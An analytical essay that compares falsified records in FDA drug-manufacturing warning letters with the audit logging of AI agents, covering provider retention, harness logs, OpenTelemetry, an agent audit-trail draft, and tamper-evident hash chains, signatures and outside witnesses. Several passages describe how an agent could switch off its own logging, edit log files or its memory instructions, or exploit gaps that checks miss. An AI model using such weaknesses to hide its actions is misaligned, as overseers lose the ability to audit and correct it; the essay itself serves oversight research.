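At a third Intas plant, in Dehradun, a quality-assurance employee asked the company's software vendor to change electronic batch records, according to the FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited MARCS-CMS 721151* (2026). One change replaced the identification number of the person who had dispensed a batch's materials with a colleague's. Neither the audit trail nor the batch record showed the change. The inspectors learned of it from the employee's written messages to the vendor, which Intas gave them during the September 2025 visit.

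Intas replied that the vendor had only corrected inaccuracies. That may be true, but it can't be checked from the records, because nobody documented the reason for the changes or opened an investigation. Similarly, even if an operator's staff cannot edit an AI agent's log through the normal interface, someone with direct access to the database may be able to, and that person may work for another company.

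The FDA's *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026) describes more ordinary failings at a small American manufacturer. Analysts at its Illinois laboratory shared one login for some of the chromatographs and had administrator rights to modify and delete data. Inspectors found deleted test runs in the computer's recycle bin, along with "trial injections", unofficial tests of real samples that analysts ran before the official one. After two trial tests of one product fell outside the limits, the analyst ran the test again from another position in the instrument, got a pass and reported only that result. Ava had instructed staff in a written procedure to run trial injections and keep them out of the raw data.

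For eight days in September 2025, the audit trail of Ava's infrared spectrometer recorded no activity, although the daily usage log showed that staff had tested drugs with the instrument during that time. The usage log proves that the audit trail was incomplete, but an analyst said the system often crashed, so an investigator cannot tell from the gap alone whether someone hid tests or the software failed.

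### The failures that recur

Similar faults appear in other warning letters. ECA Academy's *Comprehensive Data Manipulation* reports that the Czech company Interpharm Praha gave laboratory staff full access to the data-processing software. Of about 9,000 entries in its audit trail, more than 5,000 recorded deletions, manual changes to peaks and similar actions. According to ECA Academy's *Equipment Qualification, Computer System Validation and Audit Trail* (2026), the Mexican company Laboratorios Jaloma had not activated the audit trail on its gas chromatograph, and some data files were missing. ECA Academy's *Data Integrity Violations at an OTC Manufacturer* describes staff whose administrator rights let them change dates and times. RAPS's *FDA Form 483s From India* reports that inspectors watched someone overwrite the dates on culture plates with a black marker to make a test seem to have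 taken place earlier.

The table matches each failure with the ALCOA+ attribute it damages most directly. Some of these failures, such as shared logins, make falsification possible but don't prove that it happened.

| Failure | Attribute | Example | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared accounts | Attributable | Ava's analysts used one login | Inspectors checked how staff logged in |
| Analysts with administrator rights | Original | Interpharm staff could delete data and redraw peaks | The company's own audit trail |
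| Audit trail off or blank | Complete | Jaloma never activated it; Ava's had an eight-day gap | Inspectors checked the settings at Jaloma; a usage log contradicted the trail at Ava |
| Unreported trial tests | Complete | Ava reported the pass and left out the failures | Data files that remained on the system |
| Deleted or destroyed records | Enduring | Ava's deleted runs; Intas's torn printouts | The recycle bin; a rubbish truck |
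| Clocks that staff can alter | Contemporaneous | Staff at an over-the-counter drug maker could change dates and times | Inspectors checked user rights |
| False dates | Contemporaneous | Ranbaxy reported tests on dates when it had not run them | An insider |
| Changes outside the audit trail | Attributable | A vendor replaced an employee's number at Intas | Messages to the vendor |
| Audit trail that nobody read | None, if the trail itself is sound | Able released batches without checking it | Inspectors compared electronic files with reported results |

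In most of these cases, the falsifier controlled one record and overlooked another. Able's analysts changed the paper records but left the failing results in the data files. The Intas officer could destroy a balance slip but not the culture plates or a colleague's memory. The second record was often an ordinary one, such as a usage log or an email. If an AI agent's operator left a message out of its own log, the mail server's log could reveal the omission, provided that the same people could not edit both.

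Odd patterns in the records helped inspectors decide where to look, even when the patterns proved nothing. Intas had aborted hundreds of chromatography runs in less than three years. Able's log of laboratory notebooks had large, unexplained gaps in its numbering. An inspector can spot such a gap and ask for the missing notebook only if the company numbers its notebooks.

Surprise also helped the investigators. The officer at Intas acted because they were already on their way to the balance room, and the truck had not yet left. With a day's notice, the laboratory could have removed both the printouts and the rubbish.

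### What counts of warning letters measure

The available statistics count only the firms that the FDA caught and wrote to, so they cannot show how common falsification is. *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance* (Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu, 2025) reviewed 85 letters to makers of finished drugs that the FDA posted between 1 January and 9 December 2025, and found data-integrity concerns in 15% of them. The share was 60% for Indian sites, 21% for Chinese sites and 10% for American ones. But 15% of 85 is about 13 letters, so each national figure is based on just a few cases.

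Earlier shares were much higher. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that summarizes other people's analyses, gives roughly 80% for the 2016 fiscal year and 57% for 2018. The 2018 figure leaves out compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and the analysts may have defined data-integrity problems differently, so the decline does not establish that drug companies became more honest.

The FDA also changed which firms it visited. According to Pink Sheet's *First-Ever OTC Inspections Drove Surge Of FDA Warning Letters In FY 2019*, the agency worked through manufacturers it had never inspected, and a quarter of them failed to comply. Many letters went to companies that made over-the-counter products and had not tested their ingredients adequately, and a company that skips a test has no result to falsify. Suppose inspectors catch 12 falsifiers every year. If they send 15 letters, 80% of the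 letters involve falsification. If they send 80 letters because they also visited many firms with other faults, the share falls to 15%, even though the amount of falsification hasn't changed.

The total number of letters is no better a measure of misconduct. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted the letters on drugs and biological products that followed an inspection. There were 74 in fiscal year 2022, 94 in 2023, 111 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Inspections were recovering from the pandemic over much of this period, and Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA's drug quality report notes 'significant' uptick in inspections since pandemic*, reports that the agency saw inspections and the resulting letters rise together. FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* puts drug-quality inspections at 989 in 2024, still below the more than 1,300 in 2019. Hartmann and Oestreich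 add that a reorganization in October 2024 made it quicker to issue letters, which could raise the count in a given year without any change in the factories.

A better measure would be the share of randomly chosen plants where a thorough inspection finds falsified records. The FDA's choice of plants to inspect is far from random, and the Able case shows that several inspections can miss a large fraud.

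### Paperwork or honesty?

A sceptic could argue that this regulation has mainly taught companies to write procedures. Able's rules required an investigation of every failing result, but the company did not routinely train its analysts in those rules. Intas logged five incidents of lost documents from August 2020, blamed "personnel error" each time, and mostly responded with awareness training, but its employees went on destroying records. Ava's written instructions included a forbidden practice.

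The usual remedy, an outside consultant, also looks like more paperwork. Pazhayattil and colleagues found that the FDA recommended one in 87% of the letters they reviewed. Yet consultants had assessed the risks to data integrity in the Dehradun plant's software in 2024, a year before inspectors learned about the messages to the vendor. In Pink Sheet's *Top FDA Compliance Official Notes 'Revival' Of Data Integrity Fraud*, Thomas Cosgrove, then the FDA's head of manufacturing quality, warned of a "revival" of data fraud. He blamed the enormous sums at stake for the first company to apply to copy a drug whose patent is expiring, an incentive that no procedure removes.

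Record-keeping rules can expose dishonest firms even if they don't make them honest. Investigators could show what Able had done because the software had kept the failing results. Interpharm's audit trail recorded thousands of manipulations by the people it was supposed to restrain. The officer who poured acid on a printout clearly believed it could be damaging. To change a finished batch record, staff at Dehradun had to ask an outside company in writing, which created new evidence and witnesses.

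I find the reply convincing about proof but much less so about prevention. The cases come only from firms that were caught, and nobody knows how many others tore up their printouts before the inspectors arrived. Prosecutors say the conspiracy at Able ran for about six years, during which the evidence was available to anyone who opened the files. The FDA does not rely on records alone. In its letters to Intas in 2023 and Ava in 2026, it asked whether each firm would hire a "Chief Integrity Officer" with the power to protect employees who report problems anonymously.

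## What do the logs of AI agents record today?

Drug inspectors often exposed a false record by finding a second one that the falsifier had overlooked. Someone investigating an AI agent can try the same, because one tool call can leave traces in five places. When the agent emailed the customer's private information, for example, the model produced the call on the provider's servers and the harness ran it. An identity system supplied the credentials for the company's mail account, the operating system ran the program that made the connection, and the mail service accepted the message.

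| Layer | What it can capture | Who controls it | Can the agent write to it? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The input the model received and the text it returned | The provider, within settings the customer chooses | Only through the text it produces | Depends on the provider's policy and the customer's settings |
| Harness | Tool calls, permission decisions, results and sometimes reasoning | The operator | Yes, if the agent can reach the log file | As long as the operator chooses |
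| Identity system | Sign-ins, and which account received access to what | The operator or an outside identity provider | Not normally, unless it has administrator rights | Depends on the operator's settings |
| Sandbox or operating system | Programs started, files changed and connections opened, if someone has turned on auditing | Whoever runs the machine | Yes, if it has administrator rights there | Often only as long as the sandbox, unless the operator copies it elsewhere |
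| Outside service | The account used, the time and the request | The service's owner | Only by sending requests | Depends on the service's policy |

The provider's and the outside service's records are the most useful for checking the operator's account, because the operator usually can't edit them. But investigators may not be able to obtain these records, which may not be kept for long.

### What the model provider keeps

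As of November 2026, OpenAI stores two kinds of data from companies that connect their software to its models through its API: abuse-monitoring logs and application state. Abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts, responses and the output of automated classifiers. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Application state is the data a feature needs to work. The Responses API stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. OpenAI keeps agents, conversation threads and the steps of their runs until the customer deletes them.

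Customers can also apply for "Zero Data Retention", which keeps their content out of the abuse logs and turns off the storage of responses. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this option for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI runs a separate Compliance Logs Platform for enterprise customers, which also keeps data for 30 days. Customers who want a longer history must continuously download the logs and store their own copies.

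If the email's recipient complained after six weeks, the default abuse log would probably be gone, and the operator could have deleted the thread. Part 11 requires a drug company to keep an audit trail at least as long as the record it belongs to, but here the trail could disappear while the email was still in the recipient's inbox.

Customers may never receive the model's full reasoning. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed users a summary. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, used a smaller model to summarize long reasoning. Anthropic also has a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction", which suggests that it tries to stop users from getting the full text. An operator that receives only a summary can't log the full reasoning, which only the provider could have. The summary would not count as the original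 record under the drug regulators' definition.

### What the harness writes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export records of its work to a collector, a server that the customer chooses. According to Anthropic's guide *Monitoring*, the customer has to turn on the export, and then separately turn on the text of prompts, the model's replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Companies that build agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK get the same records, because the SDK runs Claude Code in the background and leaves the logging to it. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has a similar export, but only on Team and Enterprise plans, according to its own *Monitoring* page.

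With the export on and the other settings at their defaults, the entry for a finished tool call contains the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and the source of the permission decision. It also gives the sizes of the input and result in bytes, but not their content. If the company had connected its own mail tool, the entry for the permission decision would name the tool only as "mcp_tool". (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect tools to agents.) An investigator could learn that the agent had successfully used an outside tool at 10:42, but not that it had sent an email.

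Turning on argument logging helps, but Claude Code shortens any value over 512 characters and limits the whole entry to about 4,000, so a long email would be incomplete. Another setting saves each full request to the model as the harness assembled it. By default, Claude Code cuts off the copies inside the log at 60 KB, which a long run can easily exceed. It can instead write complete copies to files and put only their location in the log, but if the agent can write to that folder, it can change the evidence. Claude Code leaves reasoning out of its log of the model's replies and redacts it in the copies inside the log.

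The permission entries can mislead as well. The source "config" can mean company policy, a user's personal rules, the current permission mode or an approval the user gave earlier in the session. Anthropic notes that the entry doesn't show which applied. Claude Code also writes "config" when the permission request fails. Versions before 2.1.216 recorded such failures as "user_reject", the label for a person who had answered "No". An investigator could have mistaken a software fault for a human decision, even in logs that nobody had altered.

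Administrators can lock the export settings for the whole company. If they don't, a developer or a settings file in the project's repository can turn off a category of records. An agent with permission to edit that file could stop part of the logging in later sessions, perhaps while tidying up the configuration. Europe's draft Annex 11 would forbid this in a drug factory by requiring the audit trail to stay locked.

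Exports can also fail by accident. Some companies use a script to supply the collector's login details, and the collector receives nothing while the script is failing. The gap would look much like the eight days missing from Ava's audit trail. Claude Code numbers its events, so a missing number can reveal a lost entry. But the count restarts with each new process, and a resumed session can contain the same number twice.

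### Below and beyond the harness

A harness can record a command without recording everything the command does. If the agent runs a script called "cleanup", the harness may log only the command and its printed output. The operating system's audit log, if someone has turned it on, could show that the script deleted forty files and contacted an unfamiliar server. Such evidence may not survive for long. OpenAI deletes the data in the containers it hosts for running code when they expire. It also warns that outside tool servers follow their own retention policies, so the operator may not control how long those servers' records survive.

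To compare the layers, an investigator needs to know which entries belong to the same call. If the customer turns on tracing, Claude Code can attach a shared identifier to its requests to Anthropic's API and to some outside tool servers. Without an identifier, the investigator has to match entries by time and account, which is easy for one email but much harder when hundreds of agents send messages through one account in the same minute.

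### OpenTelemetry's common vocabulary

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for monitoring data, so that software from different companies can process it. Claude Code exports data in the OpenTelemetry format. The format's basic unit is a span, which describes one operation, such as a request to a model, and how long it took.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for running a tool. The span must include the type of operation and should include the tool's name, but the arguments and the result are "opt-in". OpenTelemetry also recommends that software leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing this content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

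OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested, and the model that responded. A developer can use these fields to find out which version of an agent failed, but they do not identify who authorized the agent. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues that an auditor needs that information, and also needs to know what constraints the agent was under and whether they held.

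The conventions are also unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing tools to keep their current version of the conventions as the default, so two products may use different names for the same thing.

### The Internet-Draft "Agent Audit Trail"

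*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) addresses audit more directly by proposing a record format for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts are not standards themselves. This one is an individual proposal that Sharif intends to become a standard, but the IETF's page for the first version listed no intended status or responsible group. The second version, from August 2026, expires in February 2027 unless Sharif updates it.

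Every record in the format must have twelve fields. They give:

- the record's own identifier, the session and the preceding record
- the time
- the agent's identifier and software version
- the type of action, its details and its outcome
- a "trust level" for how well others have verified the agent's identity
- a hash of the preceding record, which helps reveal later changes
- whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action.

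Sharif added the last field in August. Under the first version, an operator could have logged a policy check after the action had happened, and the log would have met the format without showing that the check could have prevented the action. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the new version requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, and another should follow the action. In the email case, the first record would document the authorization and the second the sending.

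To protect privacy, the format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and uses hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from data. The same data always give the same code, but nobody can reconstruct a long text from the code. If the operator kept the email in a separate store, an auditor could check that it matched the hash. If the operator deleted it, the record would still show that the agent had sent something, but not what. An auditor could likewise read the agent's reasoning only if the operator kept it separately, because the format has only an optional hash for it.

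The name of the model is another optional field, and no mandatory field identifies the person who gave the agent its task. The draft lets agents with little or no verified identity write their own records. For other agents, it recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. Sharif argues that a separate recorder has "no incentive to omit or alter records", but the operator who runs it could still have a motive, like the director who oversees both the laboratory manager and the IT administrator.

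The draft recommends keeping records for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others, much longer than OpenAI's default of 30 days.

### Five conditions for an audit

Neither format was designed to cover every question an auditor might ask. Nian and colleagues work backwards from the auditor's verdict, which has to specify an action, its context, whether the action complied with a rule, who was responsible and how far the evidence can be trusted. Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the system.

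| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The share of relevant actions in the log, and the share of necessary details preserved for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, approvals and handovers | The share of phases in the log, and the length of the missing ones |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | The share of rules that the log can decide |
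| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was behind the action | The share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | A four-step scale, from no protection to digital signatures |

Most conditions need more than one measure because a log can score well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose an agent takes ten relevant actions, and an auditor needs the tool, the arguments, the result and the approver for each. A log that lists only the tools covers 100% of the actions but only 25% of the details the auditor needs. Two logs may also each include nine of ten phases, but one may be missing a single step and the other a thousand.

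An auditor can't rely on even a detailed log if someone may have rewritten it, and protecting the log's integrity doesn't make up for missing necessary details.

Nian and colleagues prove that an auditor can decide a rule from a log only if every field needed to decide it can be recovered from the relevant entries taken together. If one needed field is missing from all of those entries, the rule is undecidable, and adding more entries of the same kind doesn't change that.

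For example, a rule might forbid an agent from contacting an outside network after reading confidential data, unless software has first removed the sensitive parts. If the log doesn't mark which data are confidential, nobody can tell from it whether the agent followed the rule, even if it lists every file and connection.

The result follows almost directly from the definition, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge when they call it "not a deep result". The definition can also be too strict. Suppose a single rule requires a manager's approval for each email and forbids sending after 6 p.m. A log that omits approvals can't prove that the agent complied, but it can still reveal a violation if it shows an email sent at 7 p.m. An operator could avoid the problem by treating the two requirements as separate rules. It is still sound practice for an operator to list the rules before deciding what to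 log.

### What the survey and the recovery tests measured

Nian and colleagues argue that current agents fall short, citing a scan of six well-known open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Their tool, Agent Audit, examined the code without running it and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accepted input from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or steal data.

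These figures measure security rather than the quality of logs. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such weaknesses can't produce trustworthy records, and an attacker who can run commands may be able to edit a log. But the count doesn't show how many of the six projects record approvals, or how many protect their logs. Only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence category.

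Nian and colleagues also ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. The scan produced 680 findings, and an automated filter dismissed 615 of them as likely false alarms. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but it shows that a raw count can far exceed the number of real problems.

Researchers have studied what an auditor could recover without logs. Their method must be in place before anything goes wrong. As each agent writes, software slightly shifts the agent's word choices according to a secret key, leaving a pattern that serves as a hidden signature. An auditor with the keys can look for these patterns in the final text and estimate which agent wrote which part.

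The experiments used groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method matched 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the method scored only 22% to 24% on a measure of attribution to agents, while other methods scored 0% to 4%. If that measure is the share of correct guesses, the method did no better than random guessing, which would be right 17% to 25% of the time with four to six agents. But the other methods scored well below chance, which suggests that the measure may be stricter.

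In the email case, the technique might indicate which of several agents wrote the sentence with the private information. It could not show which database the agent had queried or whether anyone had approved the email. The experiments didn't test whether the signature survives deliberate attempts to destroy it, such as paraphrasing the text.

Better logging doesn't have to slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues describe a program called Aegis, which runs between the model and its tools and records each call's arguments, result and permission decision. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model usually takes at least a second to respond. All these results come from the group's own tools, and it has not yet done a complete audit of a real system that meets all five conditions.

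### Who was behind the action?

Aegis only partly meets the condition on responsibility, because it records which agent made a call but not the full chain of people and agents that led to it.

Investigators often can't trace an action beyond the account used to perform it. Software usually identifies itself to a service with an API key, a secret string that works like a password, or through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If five agents and two engineers share a key, the mail service records them all as one sender. Ava's analysts caused the same problem by sharing a login, but an investigator could interview them.

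Some products use a shared identity by design. When a team works with Claude in a shared channel through Claude Tag, Claude acts under the organization's identity rather than a member's, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user fields to identify who made a request. But when an employee signs in to Claude Code through a company gateway, the exported records carry the identity the gateway verified, and the employee can't change it.

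Delegation adds links to the chain between a person's request and an agent's action. For example, an employee might ask an agent to answer a customer, the agent might give the drafting to a sub-agent, and the sub-agent might call the mail tool. If the log records every link except the employee, an auditor can see in detail how the email was sent but not who asked for it. Nian and colleagues count an action as fully attributed only if the whole chain can be recovered. Claude Code's traces can identify both a sub-agent and the agent that created it, but tracing is off by default.

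Even a complete chain of requests can omit a cause. Nian and colleagues cite research on agents that serve several users through a shared memory. Such an agent can use one user's material in another user's task, even when there is no attacker. The private information in the email might have come from a colleague's earlier session, and the chain from the employee to the mail tool would not show that.

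An investigator also needs to know whether the agent changed between its last test and the incident. The model can change even within a single task. When a Claude model refuses a request, Anthropic's servers can retry it with a different model, and Claude Code can log the switch. Under Sharif's format, a record could give the correct agent version but omit the model, so it might not show that the model had changed.

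Changes to instructions and permissions can be just as hard to reconstruct. Claude Code logs a change of permission mode, but it exports the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) only if the customer turns on an optional setting, such as the one that saves each full request. Some agents can also change their own instructions. In the OpenClaw scan, Nian and colleagues found an add-on containing instructions for the agent to edit MEMORY.md, a file that affects the agent's behaviour in later sessions. If nobody keeps earlier versions of the file, an investigator may read instructions that didn't exist when the agent acted.

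## Can a log be built so that later changes show?

Cryptography can make an agent's log tamper-evident, meaning people can still change it but others can detect the change. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces the basic method to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who worked out in the early 1990s how to timestamp digital documents.

### From a hash to a chain

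Sharif's format replaces an agent's inputs and outputs with short codes, called hashes, which are computed by a cryptographic hash function. Most of these systems use SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the length of the data. Changing a single comma gives a different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so if an auditor holds the hash of an email, the operator can't pass off another email as the original.

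Hashing each log entry separately would achieve little, because anyone who changed an entry could replace its hash as well. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its hash, and H is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Suppose the log of the email case has four entries, and the operator later changes the second entry from "blocked" to "allowed". The codes in the table are invented and only four characters long.

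| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the customer's record | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Policy check: first email blocked | 40b9 | d25a |
| 3 | Employee approves second email | e83d | 1f77 |
| 4 | Agent sends second email | 96a2 | b40c |

If the operator changes only the text, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets d25a for the second entry but finds 40b9 in the log. If the operator replaces 40b9 too, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because the software calculated e83d from 40b9. To remove every mismatch, the operator has to recompute every hash from the second entry to the end. The forged chain is then consistent, and an auditor can detect the change only by comparing its last hash with the original, 96a2, if someone kept a copy where the operator couldn't change it.

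A chain also doesn't show when entries are missing from its end. If the fourth entry is deleted, the first three still form a valid chain ending in e83d. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-designed genetic material, points out that an auditor who doesn't know how many entries to expect can't tell a shortened log from one that was always short. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a test in which a signed chain exposed altered fields and forged signatures but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

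### Signatures and destroyed keys

The recorder, the software that writes the log, digitally signs each entry with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. So an intruder who can edit the file but doesn't have the private key can no longer rebuild the chain convincingly.

However, the recorder needs its key to sign the next entry, so an intruder who takes over the whole machine may get the key and be able to sign a rewritten log. The operator has the key from the start. Nian and colleagues rank signatures highest on their four-step scale for log integrity, but whoever holds the key can still forge a signed log.

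In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a defence against intruders called forward integrity. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) gives the idea a full mathematical treatment. The recorder uses each key only briefly, then puts it through a one-way function to get the next key and destroys the old one. If the key changes with every entry, an intruder who breaks in at entry 500 finds key 500. The intruder can calculate key 501 from it but not key 499, and so can't forge the seals on the first 499 entries.

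*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) combines a similar scheme with a hash chain. A trusted server keeps a copy of the first key, from which it can calculate all the others and check every entry. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik) identifies two weaknesses in this design. An intruder could delete the newest entries before the server receives them, and an auditor who examines the log before the server has a full copy could miss changes that the server would find later.

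Ma and Tsudik propose merging the signatures on all entries into a single running signature and erasing the separate ones. To remove the last ten entries unnoticed, an intruder would need the running signature from before those entries were added, which the recorder has already erased.

Forward integrity protects only the entries written before a break-in, and it does not stop a dishonest operator, who could have copied the old keys instead of destroying them.

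### Proving one entry among a million

To check a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute it from the whole log. That is awkward if the recipient of the email wants proof of a single entry, because the rest of the log may contain other customers' data.

A Merkle tree lets an operator prove that an entry belongs to the log without revealing the other entries. The software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. If four entries have the hashes a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)). To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry, d and H(a, b). The auditor hashes the entry to get c, hashes c with d, hashes H(a, b) with the result, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

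The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. A log of one million entries needs 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes long. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries, which matches this calculation. A similar proof can show that an earlier version of a log is the unchanged beginning of the current one.

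Encryption allows more selective disclosure. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what agents may do. To reconcile record-keeping with privacy, the system erases the encrypted contents after a set period but keeps the hashes and the decisions, and it logs the erasure. The chain can still be checked afterwards.

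### Why someone else must hold the latest hash

A witness outside the operator's control can expose both a rebuilt chain and a shortened one. It only has to store the log's entry count and latest hash at regular intervals. It doesn't need to see the log's contents, so the operator can keep them confidential. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source logging package for agents that relies on this method, and notes that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to the operator's customers.

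A witness also prevents an operator from showing one history to a customer and another to a regulator. Each version can be a valid chain, so neither reader would notice the discrepancy. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten cases of this. Their recorder detected none of them from the logs alone, but detected all ten when it compared the logs with hashes it had already published.

Part 11 has no such safeguard for drug companies' closed systems. A software vendor altered a batch record for Intas's Dehradun plant. If an outside witness had held a hash of the original record, inspectors could have detected the change without finding the messages to the vendor, though they would still have needed those messages to learn who asked for it.

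Operators can lodge a hash in several places, or protect the recorder itself with secure hardware.

| Method | How it works | Whom the auditor must trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The store refuses to change or delete a file before a set date | Whoever runs the store | If the operator runs it, outsiders depend on the operator's word |
| Trusted timestamp | An authority signs the hash together with the time | The authority | The operator could get stamps for two versions and show only one |
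| Public transparency log | A public Merkle tree accepts new hashes but not changes to old ones | The log's operator, unless readers compare roots | Nobody may compare them |
| Public blockchain | Many computers keep copies of the hash | The network as a whole | The operator may publish hashes late |
| Secure hardware | An isolated part of the processor runs the recorder and signs a statement of which program it is running | The chip's maker | Actions may bypass the recorder |

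Which method is good enough depends on who might dispute the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. But as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, outsiders still have to trust the operator if the log is kept inside the operator's systems. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamp authority or a transparency log. The best-known transparency logs hold the certificates that prove websites' identities, so that anyone can look for wrongly issued ones.

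Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain for parties who have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. The recipient of the email is in that position, because they chose neither the company's agent nor its auditor. But the blockchain stores only hashes, so the recipient would still need the operator to hand over the entries. If the operator has lost them, the hash proves only that some record existed.

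A witness protects only the part of the log that its latest hash covers. If a recorder publishes a hash after every 100 events and the agent acts once a second, an operator could alter the records of up to 100 seconds of activity without detection. Someone also has to check that the hashes arrive on schedule, or an operator could delay them to gain more time to alter the log.

### What tamper evidence costs

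The cryptography is fast. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) measured about 0.1 milliseconds for a signature and less than 0.015 milliseconds for adding a hash to a chain. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding entries to a plain list, but one processor core could still record about 44,600 events a second, far more than an agent produces while it waits for a model's replies.

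Complete systems add more delay, and their tests measured different things. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, and less than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. That time includes extracting the arguments, sending them to Aegis, classifying the call and applying the operator's rules, so most of it probably comes from deciding whether to allow the call rather than from protecting the log. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Those tests did not measure whether its signed log would reveal tampering.

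Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the logging alone. For each event, their recorder took a median of 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Preparing a blockchain entry after each batch of 100 events took about 30 milliseconds, which a live system could do in the background. Publishing one hash per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These prices are projections based on a test network and assumed fees.

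The same group tested edits and deletions at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the change to the last event both times. Merkle trees revealed all the edits and deletions. The events were simulated, apart from 38 taken from real coding runs. The group did not compare the blockchain with timestamps or transparency logs in practice.

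Zhang's system took about 0.7 milliseconds to log an action that only read something and 1.3 for other actions, mostly because it saved each one to disk. It handled about 400 actions a second on a desktop computer, enough for one person's agents but perhaps not for a large company's. When Zhang changed a stored entry without going through the software, the check against the original root detected the change. The design does not defend against anyone with full control of the computer, who could rebuild the entire tree, and Zhang leaves outside witnesses and secure hardware to future work. Proofs took longer to produce as the log grew, and a test with 100,000 entries was impractical. The proof for a million entries would be 640 bytes by calculation, but this software would need improvement to produce one quickly.

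The tests provide little evidence of how these systems would perform with thousands of agents writing at once. For a single agent that waits a second or more for each model reply, protecting the log adds too little delay to justify leaving it unprotected.

### An unaltered record can still be false

If a drug analyst invented a weight, a hash chain would preserve it as faithfully as a real one. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed the same for agents in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it.

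Harnesses also lose information without any tampering. Dai and colleagues ran another coding harness, SWE-agent, as released. It accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The logs looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate record.

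The data an agent receives may be false as well. If a customer database contains the wrong address, a perfect log will show that the agent received that address and used it. In Zhang's design, the agent runs a command itself and reports the result, and the recorder checks that the report has the right format but not that it is true. A later reader can establish what the agent claimed and when, which helps in a dispute but does not prove what happened.

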